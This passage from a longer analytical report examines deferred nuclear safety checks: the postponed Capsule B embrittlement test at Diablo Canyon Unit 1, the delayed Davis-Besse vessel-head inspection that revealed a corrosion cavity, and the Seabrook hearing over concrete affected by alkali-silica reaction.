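The ten-year postponement in 2012 was meant to give the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, data it lacked on heavily irradiated steel, and had little to do with Unit 1. The institute recommended leaving Capsule B in place until it had received about twice the vessel's 60-year exposure. Sixty years of operation corresponds to 54 EFPY, so the capsule had already reached the 60-year exposure at 5.86 + 54 ÷ 3.46 = 21.5 EFPY, or about 2010. PG&E could therefore have learned what it needed to know about 60 years of operation by testing the capsule in 2012.

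PG&E also mentioned a stuck cap on Capsule B and asked for a quick decision, because if the NRC refused, the company would need time to arrange for machining, repair and replacement. Mothers for Peace (2025) wrote that earlier attempts to remove the capsule had failed.

In 2016 PG&E agreed to close the plant when its licences expired. By September 2021 its safety documents listed Capsule B as a "standby" capsule with no removal date. After power shortages, California passed a law in 2022 calling for the plant to run until 2030. PG&E put the test back on the schedule in 2023 but did not remove the capsule at the first opportunity that autumn.

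PG&E already had other samples it could have tested. According to its 2011 list, it had removed Capsules C and D at 15.9 EFPY without testing them. If they aged at the listed rate of 3.46 times that of the wall, they had the equivalent of about 35 EFPY when they were removed, more than the 32 expected in 40 years. The petitioners asked the NRC to require tests on stored capsules as well as on Capsule B.

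PG&E also postponed the ultrasonic inspection of the beltline welds, which are level with the core. According to Macdonald, the last inspection, in 2005, found one possible flaw, and the NRC moved the next from 2015 to 2025. Ultrasound checks for flaws from which a crack could start, while tests on capsule samples measure how well the steel resists a crack.

### The dispute over the older samples

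PG&E had called the data from Capsules S, Y and V "not credible" in 2003. Under NRC guidance, weld measurements should normally lie within 28 °F of the best-fitting curve, and two points fell outside that range. Macdonald argued that the data were credible and that PG&E had been wrong to set all of them aside. In his view, NRC guidance called for checking individual readings for errors, and the obvious response to doubtful readings was to collect more.

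His statistics overstate the case. He multiplied 32 per cent by three to get a 96 per cent chance that one of three sound readings would fall outside one standard deviation. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.68³, or 69 per cent, and the chance that at least two do is 24 per cent. Ordinary scatter could therefore explain the readings, but it was far from certain.

Macdonald also treated 250.9 °F as a warning from the capsule data, which PG&E then discarded. If the reconstruction above is right, that figure already came from the default values, so discarding the data did not lower it. Using the data might have lowered it, because the allowance would have been smaller. The petition also understates the distance to the limit, giving it as "slightly more than 10 °F" when it was 19 °F.

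His better argument was that two readings conflicted. He gives 233 °F for Capsule Y and 201 °F for Capsule V, which are probably the measured shifts. Capsule V came out about a decade later, and more irradiation should not make steel tougher, so one reading was probably wrong. The default formula predicts a shift of 246 °F at Capsule V's exposure. If the Capsule V reading was right, the bound was comfortably pessimistic, but if the Capsule Y reading was right, the weld was closer to its limit than Capsule V suggested. Another test could have helped settle this, and PG&E had Capsule B ready for one by 2009.

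Macdonald separately analyzed data that PG&E did accept, on how much energy the warm steel absorbs before breaking, and estimated that the vessel would reach an unacceptable condition at 43.8 EFPY, give or take 10. The petition stressed the lower end, 33.8 EFPY, which the reactor would reach in late 2023. But the upper end, 53.8 EFPY, is almost the full 60 years. An estimate this uncertain was a good reason to test soon, but a weaker reason to close the reactor at once.

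The petitioners nevertheless asked the NRC's commissioners to shut the reactor down immediately until PG&E had tested the capsules and inspected the welds and a public hearing had taken place. They cited the Yankee Rowe plant, where the commissioners had themselves intervened in 1991 over the condition of the reactor vessel. In *Declaration of Digby Macdonald, Ph.D*, Macdonald (2024) later objected that PG&E's licence renewal application relied on the same surveillance programme.

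### The NRC's answer and the court's ruling

NRC staff had set out their position in July 2023, when they approved the last postponement. The surveillance programme must follow the edition of the industry standard ASTM E 185 that applied when the operator bought the vessel (NRC, *Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 1*, 2023). For Unit 1 that was the 1970 edition, which recommends removing capsules at least three separate times, including once near the exposure expected at the end of the design life. PG&E had tested three capsules, the last of which, Capsule V, had received 1.36 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, 8 per cent more than the vessel wall was due to receive in 40 years.

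The staff concluded that PG&E had already done everything required for the original licence and that Capsule B would provide data for a renewal. By their removal in 2025, the samples would have received 1.77 times the wall's maximum 60-year exposure, within the recommended range of one to two times. PG&E then had 18 months to report the results.

An older vessel could therefore satisfy the rules with fewer tests. Macdonald argued that Unit 1 needed five capsules because of the large shift expected in its welds, and cited the 1973 edition of the standard. The regulation permits but does not require operators to use later editions, up to 1982. Since 1997 the NRC had also treated a schedule change as a licence amendment only if the change departed from the standard. Once three capsules were enough, PG&E could reschedule the fourth without an amendment.

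The two groups disagreed because the NRC had extended the original licence twice, by a total of 16 years, and PG&E had cited the additional capsules in both applications. In 2006 NRC staff had described Capsules S, Y, V and B as a four-capsule programme. The groups argued that Capsule B had become a condition of the longer licence, so postponing it amounted to an amendment. The Atomic Energy Act gives affected people a right to a hearing on an amendment, and the applicant carries the burden of proof in that hearing. This rule mattered at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire.

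The NRC refused a hearing, and the groups went to court. In January 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It found that the 2006 amendment did not mention capsule removal and that the 1970 standard still governed the original licence. It also cited 1992 documents in which PG&E and the NRC linked the extra capsules to a period beyond the original programme. These documents undercut the groups' claim that the link to licence renewal dated only from 2008. Since PG&E had no duty to remove Capsule B by a particular date, the postponement did not change its licence, and nobody had a right to a hearing.

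The court could review only the refusal of a hearing, not the safety of the postponements, because the groups had not challenged any of the four approvals within the 60-day limit. It treated each approval as a separate decision and held that posting the documents in the NRC's online library was sufficient notice. As a result, PG&E had to justify each new date but never the 18-year delay as a whole, and most of the approvals were too old to challenge by the time the pattern was obvious.

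Even so, the Ninth Circuit shared the groups' concern about repeated postponement. The judges noted that PG&E had last tested a capsule about two decades earlier, and that even longer had passed since one had produced credible data. They called Capsule B "a critical data source about the future integrity of the reactor vessel" and warned that a renewed licence might face a legal challenge if PG&E delayed it again.

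### The renewal and the test report

PG&E removed Capsule B three months later. Unit 1's original licence had expired in November 2024, but US rules let a reactor keep operating while the NRC considers a timely renewal application. According to the NRC, PG&E last supplemented its application on 11 February 2026. The NRC approved the renewal on 2 April, and POWER's *NRC Extends Operating License for California's Diablo Canyon Nuclear Plant* gives Unit 1's new expiry date as 2 November 2044. The state legislature must still approve operation beyond 2030.

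The NRC received the summary report on Capsule B in June, about 14 months after the capsule was removed and within the 18 months allowed. *Current Status* (Hayes, 2026), a presentation by the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant, describes PG&E's conclusion that the vessel will continue to meet NRC requirements. The staff had justified the schedule by the needs of licence renewal, but the NRC decided on the renewal two months before it received the report.

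PG&E's *Testing Results Further Support Diablo Canyon Safety and Reliability* says that the plant is safe to operate through 2045 and cites "new independent analysis" for Unit 1. Westinghouse had tested the samples for PG&E. Mark Kirk, a nuclear engineer hired by the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state body, provided a more independent check. He found Westinghouse's results credible and agreed that they showed the plant meeting federal standards until at least 2045, according to *Safety committee reviews embrittlement data from Diablo Canyon*, a report on a committee meeting by the local radio station KCBX. Kirk had reported on the vessel before, and Macdonald (2024) attached that work to *Opening Testimony of Digby Macdonald*. The committee had also received reassuring advice from a consultant about a five-year extension before the test, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Ex-NRC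 engineer tells Calif. State government Diablo Canyon Unit 1 is safe* (2024).

Raluca Scarlat, a nuclear engineer on the committee, considered the plant safe to operate but wanted to know what had happened to the samples after they left the capsule, and how anyone could be sure the measured values were correct. The committee voted for further review, as she had recommended. State legislator Dawn Addis called for third-party verification. The NRC had expected to finish its own review by 1 October and promised to publish it, but KCBX does not mention an NRC assessment.

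Neither PG&E's announcement nor KCBX's report gives a temperature, so readers cannot tell from them how much margin remains. At Capsule B's exposure of 3.56 × 10¹⁹, the default formula predicts a shift of about 302 °F for metal like that in weld 3-442C. A much smaller measured shift would mean that the bound was pessimistic, while a larger one would mean that the chemistry factor was too low for this metal, even if PG&E could still meet the limit by another method.

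According to the petition, the 1992 capsules held samples of the limiting plate but lacked the weld specimens that capsules S, Y and V contained. Plate samples alone could not confirm the prediction for the weld. In 1992, PG&E had described the capsules more broadly, promising data on "the limiting materials".

### Judging the wait

If the result stands, it is good news about the steel, but it is weak evidence on whether PG&E and the NRC were right to wait. In an invented example, a careful postponement carries a 1 per cent chance of a bad test result and a reckless one carries a 20 per cent chance. A good result is likely either way, so someone who first thought the decision equally likely to be careful or reckless should raise the probability that it was careful only from 50 to 55 per cent. The NRC also accepted a deferral at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where the later inspection found a cavity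 in the reactor head.

It is fairer to judge the decisions by what PG&E and the NRC knew at the time. The best argument for waiting is that Capsule V had already received more neutron exposure than the vessel wall. At a constant rate of exposure, the wall would have reached the capsule's level at about 34.5 EFPY, around autumn 2024, so for most of the postponement PG&E was running the vessel within the range it had tested. However, PG&E had declared the test data not credible, and two of the readings conflicted.

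The 2012 decision is the hardest to defend, because Capsule B had already received the 60-year exposure and waiting another ten years mainly served an industry database. The stuck cap made removal harder, but PG&E had to deal with it eventually.

An earlier test would also have left more time to act on a bad result. About 40 per cent of the neutrons that the wall had received by April 2025 arrived after 20.7 EFPY, the removal date approved in 2006. If PG&E had been warned in 2009, it could have rearranged the fuel so that fewer neutrons reached the weld. By 2025, it could have reversed the damage only by annealing the vessel (heating it to restore its toughness).

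The NRC had less to lose by waiting in April 2026. The old licence remained in force until the NRC decided on the renewal, so Unit 1 could have kept running for the two months until the report arrived.

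## Davis-Besse: an inspection deferred and a cavity found

In late 2001 the NRC let FirstEnergy, the operator of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, delay inspecting the reactor's vessel head by seven weeks. The delay was far shorter than the one for Diablo Canyon's capsule, and the NRC had a risk calculation to support it. When FirstEnergy inspected the head, it found cracks about as bad as NRC staff had predicted, but it also found that acid had eaten through the steel around one of the cracked tubes.

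### A request with a deadline

The vessel head at Davis-Besse was a steel cap 18 feet (5.5 m) across and 6 inches (15 cm) thick. Tubes called nozzles passed through the head and held the control-rod drives. The nozzles were made of alloy 600, a nickel alloy that can crack in hot reactor water. Operators at many plants had found axial cracks, which run along the length of a nozzle. The NRC did not treat these as urgent because they grew slowly and were unlikely to break a nozzle. A circumferential crack, which runs around the nozzle, is more dangerous because the pressure could eject the nozzle and let coolant escape through the hole.

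In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed large circumferential cracks. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative arm of the US Congress, the NRC and the industry then identified twelve reactors that already had cracked nozzles or were highly susceptible to them, including Davis-Besse. In August the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, which asked the operators for their plans to inspect the nozzles by 31 December. An operator that wanted to wait longer could instead explain why its reactor would meet the safety requirements until the inspection. The bulletin required operators to respond, but not to inspect.

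Only two of the highly susceptible reactors had no inspection planned by the deadline. One was D.C. Cook Unit 2, which the NRC allowed to run until mid-January because it had already been shut for about a month that autumn. The other was Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown on 31 March 2002.

The 31 December deadline was hard to defend because it had no scientific basis, according to the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), reproduced this finding in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. Staff had chosen the date to give operators five months to prepare, much as ASN based the limit at Flamanville on the time needed to make a new head. When staff had to explain why 31 December mattered more than 1 January, they could not. The same objection would apply to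 any date chosen for convenience.

An index of documents from the NRC shows that agency staff were circulating draft shutdown orders by 30 October. On 21 November the director of reactor regulation forwarded one to the commissioners. At the end of the month the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, and the NRC formally accepted on 4 December.

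### The case for seven more weeks

The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a reactor, so its staff borrowed the guidance for licence amendments. That guidance lists five principles: the plant should meet the existing requirements, keep several layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage, and monitor the effects of the decision. In September, staff judged that Davis-Besse met only the first. In briefings on 29 and 30 November they still considered the monitoring principle unmet, according to GAO. The written explanation that the NRC sent to FirstEnergy a year later does not address whether the plant met that principle.

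The calculation of the added risk had three inputs:

added risk = nozzle failures per year × chance of core damage after a failure × length of the delay in years

0.02 × 0.0027 × 0.1 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁶

The NRC revised this to 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000. The table separates what people observed from what they assumed or calculated.

| Input | Value or claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nozzle failure | 1 in 50 per year | Calculated by the NRC, partly from FirstEnergy's information |
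| Core damage after a failure | 1 in 370 | Calculated by FirstEnergy |
| Length of the delay | 0.1 year | Known, but rounded down: 47 days is 0.13 year |
| Earlier inspections of the head | Credit for 1996 only | Observed, but more than five years old |
| Cracks at Davis-Besse | Types and sizes that staff predicted | Assumed, with support from observations at similar plants |
| Crack growth in seven weeks | Too small to matter | Projected from estimated growth rates |
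| Corrosion of the head | Left out | Assumed that leaking coolant would turn to steam |

FirstEnergy had also inspected the head in 1998 and 2000, but its records were so poor that the NRC staff gave it no credit for either inspection, which raised the estimated risk. Other choices lowered the estimate, which would have been 7 × 10⁻⁶ if the staff had used the exact length of the delay. The NRC told GAO that it had reduced 5.4 to 5 "to account for uncertainties", although allowing for uncertainty would normally raise a risk estimate. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, thought that a proper uncertainty analysis would have left the number with little value.

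Even this estimate exceeded the limit in the NRC's own guidelines. The added risk was 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year before it was multiplied by the length of the delay, and the NRC would generally reject a licence change that added 1 × 10⁻⁵ or more per year. The increase was also about as large as the plant's baseline risk of core damage, which was between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

NRC officials replied that the situation would last only seven weeks and that they had accepted much higher risks elsewhere. In February 2004 they offered a new calculation that spread the risk of those seven weeks over a full year and assumed no added risk for the rest of it. This lowered the figure to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, inside the range the NRC might accept after further analysis. The consultants compared this to a motorist who drives at 100 miles per hour for a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage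 for the rest, and claims an average speed of 10 miles per hour.

The NRC's estimate of the added risk at Davis-Besse also exceeded a guideline that accounts for how long a risk lasts. Some credit for a short delay is reasonable, since seven weeks of a given risk is better than a year of it. For temporary changes such as taking equipment out of service, the NRC suggested a ceiling of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on the total added probability, a tenth of its figure for Davis-Besse. GAO conceded that this guideline did not directly apply, but an NRC official involved in the decision had cited it in support.

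FirstEnergy also offered two compensating measures, neither of which could have provided more information about the condition of the head. It would lower the operating temperature from 605 °F to 598 °F (318 °C to 314 °C) to slow the cracking, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official dismissed the measures as "window dressing", because such a small temperature change would hardly affect cracks in seven weeks. NRC staff thought a dedicated operator would significantly reduce the risk, but learned after approving the delay that the operator would have other duties too. Meserve maintained that the NRC soon cleared up the misunderstanding and that it had not affected the risk assessment.

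### What lay under the deposits

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February 2002. It cleared about 900 pounds (410 kg) of boric acid crystals and powder from the head and found three cracked nozzles. On 7 March it discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple. The acid had corroded through the full 6 inches of carbon steel and stopped at the stainless steel lining, which was three-sixteenths of an inch (5 mm) thick.

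The lining was now holding back the reactor's pressure, which it was not meant to do. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, coolant would have escaped from the vessel. If the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

In May 2004 the NRC published a preliminary estimate that the reactor could have run for 2 to 13 months after 16 February 2002 before the head failed. It cautioned that the cracks in the lining were complex and that it knew little about how fast the cracks and corrosion would have progressed. At the lower estimate, the head would have failed in mid-April 2002, about two weeks after the shutdown date that FirstEnergy had originally wanted. When GAO reported later that month, the NRC had not yet estimated how likely it was that the damage would have led to a core-damage accident.

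The risk calculation had allowed for one failure in 50 years, yet this head would probably have failed within about a year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the second describes a single head already known to be damaged. But they show that the calculation had little to do with the actual danger.

### Why the calculation left out corrosion

Meserve stressed that the cracks were within the range staff had predicted and that none posed an immediate hazard. Although the bound on cracking was correct, it did not show that the head was safe, because it covered only one way the head could fail.

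Reactor coolant contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When hot coolant leaks out, it usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals that do not corrode steel, which is apparently what NRC staff expected at Davis-Besse. But some liquid can remain under a crust of crystals, where evaporation concentrates the acid and makes it far more corrosive. The calculation also ignored axial cracks because they seldom break a nozzle, although they can leak coolant and provide a long crevice near the steel where it can concentrate.

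This was a known danger. In tests that Westinghouse reported in 1987, boric acid removed carbon steel at about 0.4 inches a month. At that rate it would remove about 0.6 inches in seven weeks and corrode through a 6-inch head in 15 months, less than the two years or so between Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdowns. A short delay could therefore matter a good deal for corrosion, even though it mattered little for slow-growing cracks.

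In an internal memo from December 1994, the NRC recognised that a leak through a cracked nozzle could corrode the vessel head. It set the problem aside because some analyses suggested that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. The NRC had no reliable way to confirm this bounding assumption. It rarely inspected plants' corrosion programmes, and it abolished those inspections in 2000. NRC inspectors later concluded that the corrosion at Davis-Besse had gone undetected for at least four years.

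The damage was partly unexpected. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department summary of the NRC's own review, reports only two earlier cases of such damage to a vessel head, both in 1987 and neither involving alloy 600 nozzles. But according to the review, the NRC and the industry had recognised the potential for such an event about ten years before it happened at Davis-Besse.

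There were signs at the plant as well. GAO lists several that NRC inspectors knew about:

- Boric acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002.
- FirstEnergy had to clean the air coolers in the containment building 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, after seldom needing to clean them before.
- The monitors' filters also collected rust particles, a product of corroding carbon steel.

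A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he showed one of the NRC's resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head. The inspector did not remember the photographs, but said he would not have thought them significant and would have assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting. FirstEnergy's records indicated that it had cleaned the head, but it had left some of the deposits in place. Its staff could reach the head only through 5-by-7-inch openings, and the company had put off improving access for more than a decade, mainly because of cost.

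The plant also monitored leakage, which could rule out a large leak but not corrosion of the head. The NRC required operators to act if unexplained leakage exceeded 1 gallon (3.8 litres) a minute, a limit too high to catch this leak. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. Total unexplained leakage had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, but the NRC did not pursue this because the figure was well below the limit. The measurement was also crude and could be negative on some days.

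An NRC official told Ideastream Public Media's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that the agency would have shut the plant down immediately if it had known about the hole. That is plausible, but nobody could have found the hole without shutting the reactor down and clearing the head.

### Whether the NRC demanded proof of danger

The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three had circumferential cracks. FirstEnergy had not recently examined all of its nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The plant's operating rules allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel or its nozzles, and required a shutdown within 36 hours if the operator found any.

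The agency nevertheless decided that it could not order a shutdown for breach of this rule without more direct proof of a leak. GAO called this a "Catch-22", because FirstEnergy could get that proof only by shutting down and inspecting. The Inspector General's report of December 2002 found that the NRC appeared to have informally required "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough.

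This criticism concerns both the burden and the standard of proof, since the NRC would have had to prove the danger with certainty. Meserve rejected it on behalf of the commissioners. He agreed that an order based on the leakage rule needed a known leak, but explained that the draft order was based instead on the need for reasonable assurance of safety, which did not require absolute proof. He wrote that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date, so on his account FirstEnergy had the burden of proof throughout.

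Meserve's description of the law seems right, but the events of late November fit the Inspector General's criticism better. NRC managers asked their staff whether they were concerned about letting the plant run until mid-February. Some were, but none told managers that the cracking was likely to be bad enough to eject a nozzle, and the NRC dropped the order. If the burden of proof had been on FirstEnergy, the staff would have had to ask whether the company had shown that the cracking was not that bad. The director of reactor regulation told the Inspector General that he had never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis, although Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered him raising such doubts. But "absolute proof" is probably too strong, because the threat of an order did persuade FirstEnergy to shut down six weeks earlier than it had planned.

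The Inspector General also concluded that the NRC had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve called this incorrect and said the expert staff had unanimously agreed that there was no significant safety concern. But one official told GAO that he had favoured the order because there was too little data to show that a nozzle failure was sufficiently unlikely. GAO found nothing in the NRC's files to support or refute the Inspector General's conclusion, partly because the agency had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision. Meserve accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner.

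NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, argued that the cracks and leaks found in the inspection vindicated the staff who had wanted a shutdown. Meserve argued that the same cracks vindicated the decision to wait, and that it was unfair to judge that decision by corrosion nobody knew about. He had a point about hindsight, and GAO did not necessarily question the decision itself, given what the NRC knew. But even without hindsight there was a reason to inspect sooner, because the NRC knew in 2001 that boric acid could corrode a vessel head, that Davis-Besse probably had a leak, and that nobody had examined all of the nozzles recently.

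### What the NRC changed

The NRC allowed Davis-Besse to restart in March 2004, after FirstEnergy fitted a new head and replaced the plant's management. The shutdown cost the company about $640 million.

From February 2003 the NRC required operators to examine their vessel heads more extensively. The old requirements had let inspectors leave the insulation in place, so they could not see every nozzle. The new requirements were temporary, and the date for permanent rules slipped from June 2004 to June 2006. The agency also trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and told them to follow up long-standing problems that had not yet become formal findings. The Inspector General issued a second report, on the signs missed in 2000. Replying for the NRC staff in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) accepted that the agency's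 programmes needed improvement.

Better leak detection came more slowly. France and Sweden had installed more sensitive systems, but the NRC doubted that these could detect the tiny leaks typical of cracked nozzles. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), FirstEnergy, hoping to avoid more stringent inspections, offered to install a system already used at a dozen European and Canadian plants. An NRC official said the agency would weigh costs and benefits before requiring such systems at other plants, unless public safety made them necessary. The NRC planned to decide in 2005.

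GAO recommended written guidance on when to shut a plant down, including how to judge the quality of the evidence. The NRC refused, saying that its existing rules were sufficient in most cases and that senior managers could decide the rest. In a letter, the NRC (2004) also complained that GAO's draft did not give a balanced account of the NRC's actions. By March 2004 the NRC had carried out 21 of the 51 improvements that GAO was tracking. It had indefinitely postponed another, for lack of resources: a review of how to estimate the risk from components with no moving parts, such as reactor vessels.

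## Seabrook: who had to prove that the tests matched the plant

The groups at Diablo Canyon never got a hearing, so PG&E did not have to defend its assumptions before a judge. A local group did get a hearing at Seabrook, a single-reactor plant on the coast of New Hampshire. The plant's concrete is slowly swelling, and the operator, NextEra, argued from laboratory tests that the buildings are still strong enough. In August 2020 the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a three-judge panel that hears disputes over NRC licences, accepted this argument but found four further conditions necessary.

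### Concrete that swells

Concrete consists of gravel or crushed stone (the coarse aggregate) and sand, held together by cement. The water in its pores is alkaline and reacts with the silica in some kinds of stone and sand. This alkali-silica reaction (ASR) produces a gel that swells as it absorbs water and cracks the concrete from the inside. A pattern of cracks, often with dark stains, can take years to appear on the surface. Operators can brace a swelling wall, but they have to replace the concrete to stop the expansion.

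Seabrook's builders unknowingly used a stone that reacts very slowly, and the standard screening test of the time was poor at detecting such stone. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2020), NextEra found the cracks in an electrical tunnel in 2009, and samples drilled from the walls confirmed ASR in August 2010. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NextEra at first attributed the cracks to ordinary shrinkage. Seabrook is the only US nuclear plant known to have ASR.

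ASR can weaken the concrete, and the swelling also pushes on neighbouring parts of the building and stretches the steel bars inside the walls. A wall is acceptable if:

load from weight, wind, earthquakes and so on + load from swelling ≤ strength of the wall

NextEra's laboratory tests concerned the right-hand side.

### The laboratory tests

The building codes that apply to Seabrook have no method for dealing with ASR. NextEra could have measured the strength of cores (cylinders of concrete drilled from the plant's walls), but it argued that cores are misleading. In a wall, the steel bars resist the swelling from ASR and squeeze the concrete, which offsets some of the damage. Cutting out a core removes this support.

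NextEra therefore paid for tests on large reinforced specimens at the University of Texas at Austin, which ran from late 2013 to February 2016. Its consultant, MPR Associates, modelled the specimens on a 2-foot-thick (60 cm) wall of the electrical tunnel. To make them swell within a reasonable time, the team took half of the coarse aggregate from a New Mexico quarry with highly reactive stone, used reactive sand, and added a substance to speed up the reaction. The laboratory then loaded the specimens to test their resistance to bending and shear (one part of a wall sliding past another), and the concrete's grip on steel bars and anchor bolts, but it did not test compression.

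Cores from the swollen specimens had lost stiffness, compressive strength and tensile strength. The reinforced specimens showed no loss in any kind of strength tested, although they had swelled more than any concrete at the plant. NextEra concluded that it could keep using the original concrete properties to calculate the buildings' strength, as long as their expansion stayed within the tested range.

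The bound is the edge of that range, not the point at which walls become weaker. NextEra acknowledged that it could not continue testing until strength clearly changed, because it had too few specimens and the wrong kind of test. The tests therefore cannot show whether strength declines gradually or drops suddenly beyond the edge. NextEra can leave this question open only if it can tell how far the plant's walls have expanded.

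Inspectors measure expansion along a wall by adding up the widths of the cracks that cross a line and dividing by the line's length. Five cracks of 0.2 mm on a one-metre line, for example, give 1.0 mm per metre (mm/m). The table shows what NextEra does at each level. The last row comes from four NRC engineers, in *Affidavit of Angela Buford, Bryce Lehman, Jacob Philip, and George Thomas*.

| Expansion along the wall | NextEra's response |
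|---|---|
| No sign of ASR | Inspect every five or ten years |
| Signs of ASR, below 1.0 mm/m | Measure every 30 months |
| 1.0 mm/m or more | Install an extensometer and measure every six months |
| Above 2.0 mm/m | Examine and analyse further, and consider repairs |

An extensometer is a rod in a borehole that measures how much a wall has thickened. A typical Seabrook wall has no steel bars running through its thickness, so badly affected concrete expands most in that direction, where surface cracks do not show it. The instrument registers only the growth since its installation. NextEra estimates the earlier growth from the stiffness of the core that came out of the borehole:

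total expansion = expansion inferred from the core's stiffness + growth measured since installation

The Texas tests supplied the expansion limit, the 1.0 mm/m threshold for installing an extensometer, and the formula for inferring past expansion from stiffness. An error in the tests could therefore affect both the limit and the measurements meant to show whether a wall is approaching it.

The limit on expansion through the wall, which applies to shear, bending and the grip on steel bars, is confidential. When the NRC (2020) announced the decision, it released a version without the proprietary information, in which the figure is blank, so people outside the NRC and the companies involved cannot work out the margin.

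### The challenge from C-10

In April 2017, the C-10 Research and Education Foundation, a group of more than 700 members, asked for a hearing. The board combined five of the group's ten objections into a single claim that the tests did not represent the progress of ASR at Seabrook, and that the monitoring, acceptance limits and inspection intervals were therefore inadequate. NextEra appealed to the NRC's commissioners and lost.

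C-10's only expert was Victor Saouma, a civil engineer at the University of Colorado who had written a four-volume report on ASR for the NRC. NextEra called eight witnesses, including Oguzhan Bayrak, who had led the tests. The NRC staff called four.

Saouma argued that the reaction in the specimens came mainly from the sand, whereas at Seabrook it came from the coarse aggregate. Sand reacts faster, but coarse aggregate eventually causes more expansion, and he expected the two to produce different crack patterns. He also pointed out that the specimens had swelled in hot, humid conditions, which encourage surface cracks. The surface of a wall in New Hampshire is drier, and ASR needs a relative humidity of about 80 per cent, so a wall there could crack inside while its surface looked sound. A study of dams in the south-western United States gave this some support, finding that in three of them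 most of the concrete was damp enough to keep expanding but the outer few inches were too dry.

Saouma argued that surface cracks might stay below 1.0 mm/m while the wall's thickness grew towards the limit. If so, NextEra would not install the instrument that could detect the growth. He did not claim that the chemistry of the stone affects how strong a wall is.

Bayrak replied that the tests were never meant to model the chemical reaction. NextEra had matched the features it considered important for strength, such as the size and roughness of the stone. It argued that an exact copy of Seabrook's concrete would have swelled too slowly to be useful. The NRC staff accepted that the stone was different but considered the specimens "representative and/or bounding". The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advises the commissioners, had called them highly representative.

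The staff's "and/or" joined two separate claims. Specimens that have swelled more than the plant's walls can set a cautious limit on strength even if their chemistry is different. But extra swelling does not make them reliable for determining how surface cracks relate to expansion deep inside a different concrete. The specimens have to be representative for that, and NextEra's answer on this point was weak.

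C-10 also asked for data comparing the minerals in the plant's stone with those in the specimens. NextEra replied that it had already supplied such data, but the board ordered it to hand over anything else it had. NextEra produced one document, which compared stone from a New Mexico quarry with Seabrook's. Saouma objected that the document did not directly compare the minerals or make clear whether the laboratory had used the New Mexico stone.

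### The burden and standard of proof

Under the NRC's hearing rules, the opponent must first meet a "burden of going forward" by producing enough evidence or expert testimony to establish its claim if nobody answered it. The burden of proof then falls on the applicant. The NRC staff have no burden, although the board considers their evaluation.

NextEra had to show reasonable assurance of safety by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). The commissioners have refused to equate "reasonable assurance" with 95 per cent confidence or any other figure. They define it as compliance with the rules and sound technical judgement on the facts of each case. The NRC had no specific rules on ASR, and in November 2019 it rejected a petition to write some. The outcome therefore depended heavily on which experts the judges believed.

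C-10, the opponent, had to support each claim with evidence before NextEra had to answer it, and this led to different results for two claims that relied on the missing mineral comparison. Saouma had testified, with support from published studies, that the type of stone affects crack patterns and the rate of expansion. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board found this sufficient, so NextEra had to prove that surface cracks were a reliable guide at Seabrook. C-10 also claimed that different stone could make the formula for inferring past expansion from stiffness inaccurate. Saouma had given no evidence for this, and the board dropped the claim without requiring NextEra to answer it, so the ruling doesn't show that the formula works for Seabrook's stone.

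An initial burden on the challenger is reasonable because an applicant cannot disprove every possible objection. But the operator holds most of the data on its own concrete, and C-10 needed a specialist and a court-style order to get one more document.

C-10 largely won the argument about surface cracks. Buford and colleagues recount that the board was concerned that the test data did not represent the chemistry and structure of Seabrook's stone well enough, so a wall might approach the limit through its thickness before its surface cracks reached 1.0 mm/m. The board wrote that several aspects of NextEra's application would have ruled out reasonable assurance if left unchanged. It added conditions to fix them and decided the case in NextEra's favour.

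NextEra had therefore failed to prove the case it submitted, but the board required more monitoring instead of refusing the amendment. The timing may have made this outcome more likely. The NRC staff had issued the amendment on 11 March 2019, six months before the hearing, and renewed the plant's licence for 20 years the next day. The rules allow the staff to issue an amendment before a hearing if they find that it involves "no significant hazards consideration". C-10 asked the commissioners to suspend both decisions. They declined, partly because the board could still change or revoke the amendment later. By the time the board ruled, the amendment had been in force for 17 months.

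### The four conditions

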